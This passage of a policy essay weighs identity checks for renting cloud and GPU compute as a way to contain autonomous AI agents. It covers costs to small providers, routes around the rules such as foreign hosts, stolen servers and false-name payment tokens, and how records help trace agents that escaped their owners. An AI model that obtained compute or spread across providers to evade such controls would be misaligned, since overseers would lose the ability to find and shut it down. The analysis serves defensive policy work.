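Stricter checks would also shut some people out. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worries that providers might have to refuse people under repressive governments, who have good reasons not to give their names. Providers would also refuse anyone without a passport or driving licence. If they used the best document system in the DHS tests and the liveness system that stopped every attack, about 9 percent of honest customers with valid documents would fail at least one of the two checks on their first try, assuming the systems' error rates stayed the same and their errors were independent.

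One answer is to let people without documents rent something small, such as a single server with no GPU. An agent running on its own weights couldn't do much with that server, but an agent using a hosted model could, so the company hosting the model would have to do more of the checking. Ansari points out that this is harder than checking customers who train models, because requests to a hosted model are small, very numerous and often automated.

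### Small providers and ways around the rules

One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. For a provider that gains 10,000 customers in the first year, that is more than $100 per new customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) calls such checks especially burdensome for small businesses, and CCIA expects some providers to drop free security services to pay for the checks.

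The Commerce Department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cites a survey in which global banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. The bank figures are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking someone renting a GPU, since AWS in India already checks individuals' documents at sign-up. Small providers could also pay a specialist firm to do the checks. Exempting small providers would be cheaper still, and each has few machines, but agents could then spread across many of these providers.

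Critics also doubt that the checks would work. In 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) concluded that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure, and that the market in stolen and fake identities would grow to meet demand. But the committee was judging the effect on foreign hackers, and it said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs. Nosyk and colleagues found correlations for phishing domains that suggest checks can reduce abuse, at least at the seller that carries them out.

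Customers could also go abroad. The Coalition expects foreign providers to gain business because they would be cheaper and ask fewer questions. This would seriously weaken a purely American rule, though less against large populations of agents than against small ones. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that American technology companies owned most of the world's data centres big enough for a large training run. The Remote Access Security Act might extend American control over some chips abroad, though its sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese firms.

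As an example of another way around the rules, CCIA cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that took over routers, modems and security cameras. Such devices can hide where an attack comes from, but they can't run a large AI model. Stolen GPU servers could, and identity checks at sign-up wouldn't prevent that. CISA and its partners also warn that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell machines they have leased or stolen from legitimate companies, so a provider may not know who is using its hardware.

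Pushing abusers elsewhere can sometimes help. The agencies hope that blocking bulletproof hosts will force criminals to use companies that respond to complaints and takedown requests. Similarly, if stricter marketplaces drove agents towards the big clouds, the agents would face lower quotas and staff who can close their accounts.

### Lawful agents

Most agents that rent machines will be doing what their owners want, and stricter checks would slow them too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a partial remedy called KYAPay, a digital token that combines a verified identity with payment details. The owner would verify their identity once, and the agent could then use the token to sign up for a new service and pay in one step. As with Stripe's service, anyone who got a token under a false name could use it in many places.

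*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register as "A-corps", and requiring businesses to check their credentials. A lighter version would apply mainly to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would leave out GPU rental, the purchase that matters most here, unless regulators counted compute as critical infrastructure.

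It is less clear what to do about agents that have no owner but break no laws. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that banning them all would cut them off from honest work and push them towards crime. Ball would give each agent a lasting identifier, blacklist those that commit crimes and freeze their assets. This might give agents a reason to behave, but it would also let agents that nobody had authorised hold ordinary accounts. Ball still thinks anonymous AWS accounts probably shouldn't have access to large amounts of compute.

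### When an agent has already caused trouble

Identity records can be useful even if they delay an agent by only a day. If a company traces an attack to a rented server and complains to the provider, the provider can find the account and close it without knowing anyone's name. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, count the provider's ability to restrict or shut off access at any stage as an advantage of rented compute.

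A name helps responders find the rest of the population. They can call the account holder, who may be an owner who has lost control of the agent, like the AWS customer with the $6,531 bill. The owner can explain what the agent was supposed to do and cancel its other accounts and passwords. If the account holder is a victim of account theft, they can hand over login records, and a paid helper may know who sent the money. If the provider has only an email address and a wallet, it can close the account but may have to wait for the next complaint.

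Real names also help after an attacker has abandoned the account, because investigators still have somebody to question. Egan and Heim propose that providers record refusals as well as approvals, which could show where else an agent had tried to rent computing power.

Investigators would still have to be quick. Rules like the American draft and India's directions keep identity records available for years. But Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google's standard period for hosted models is 90 days. An investigator who starts six months later may learn who held an account but not what the agent did with it.

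Identification may also deter people from helping agents. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* explains that the checks rest partly on the theory that criminals don't want to be identified. A helper with a job and a bank account probably doesn't want to be either, though an agent may not care. Ball reports having met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-supporting agents. They might reconsider if the first servers had to be in their own names.
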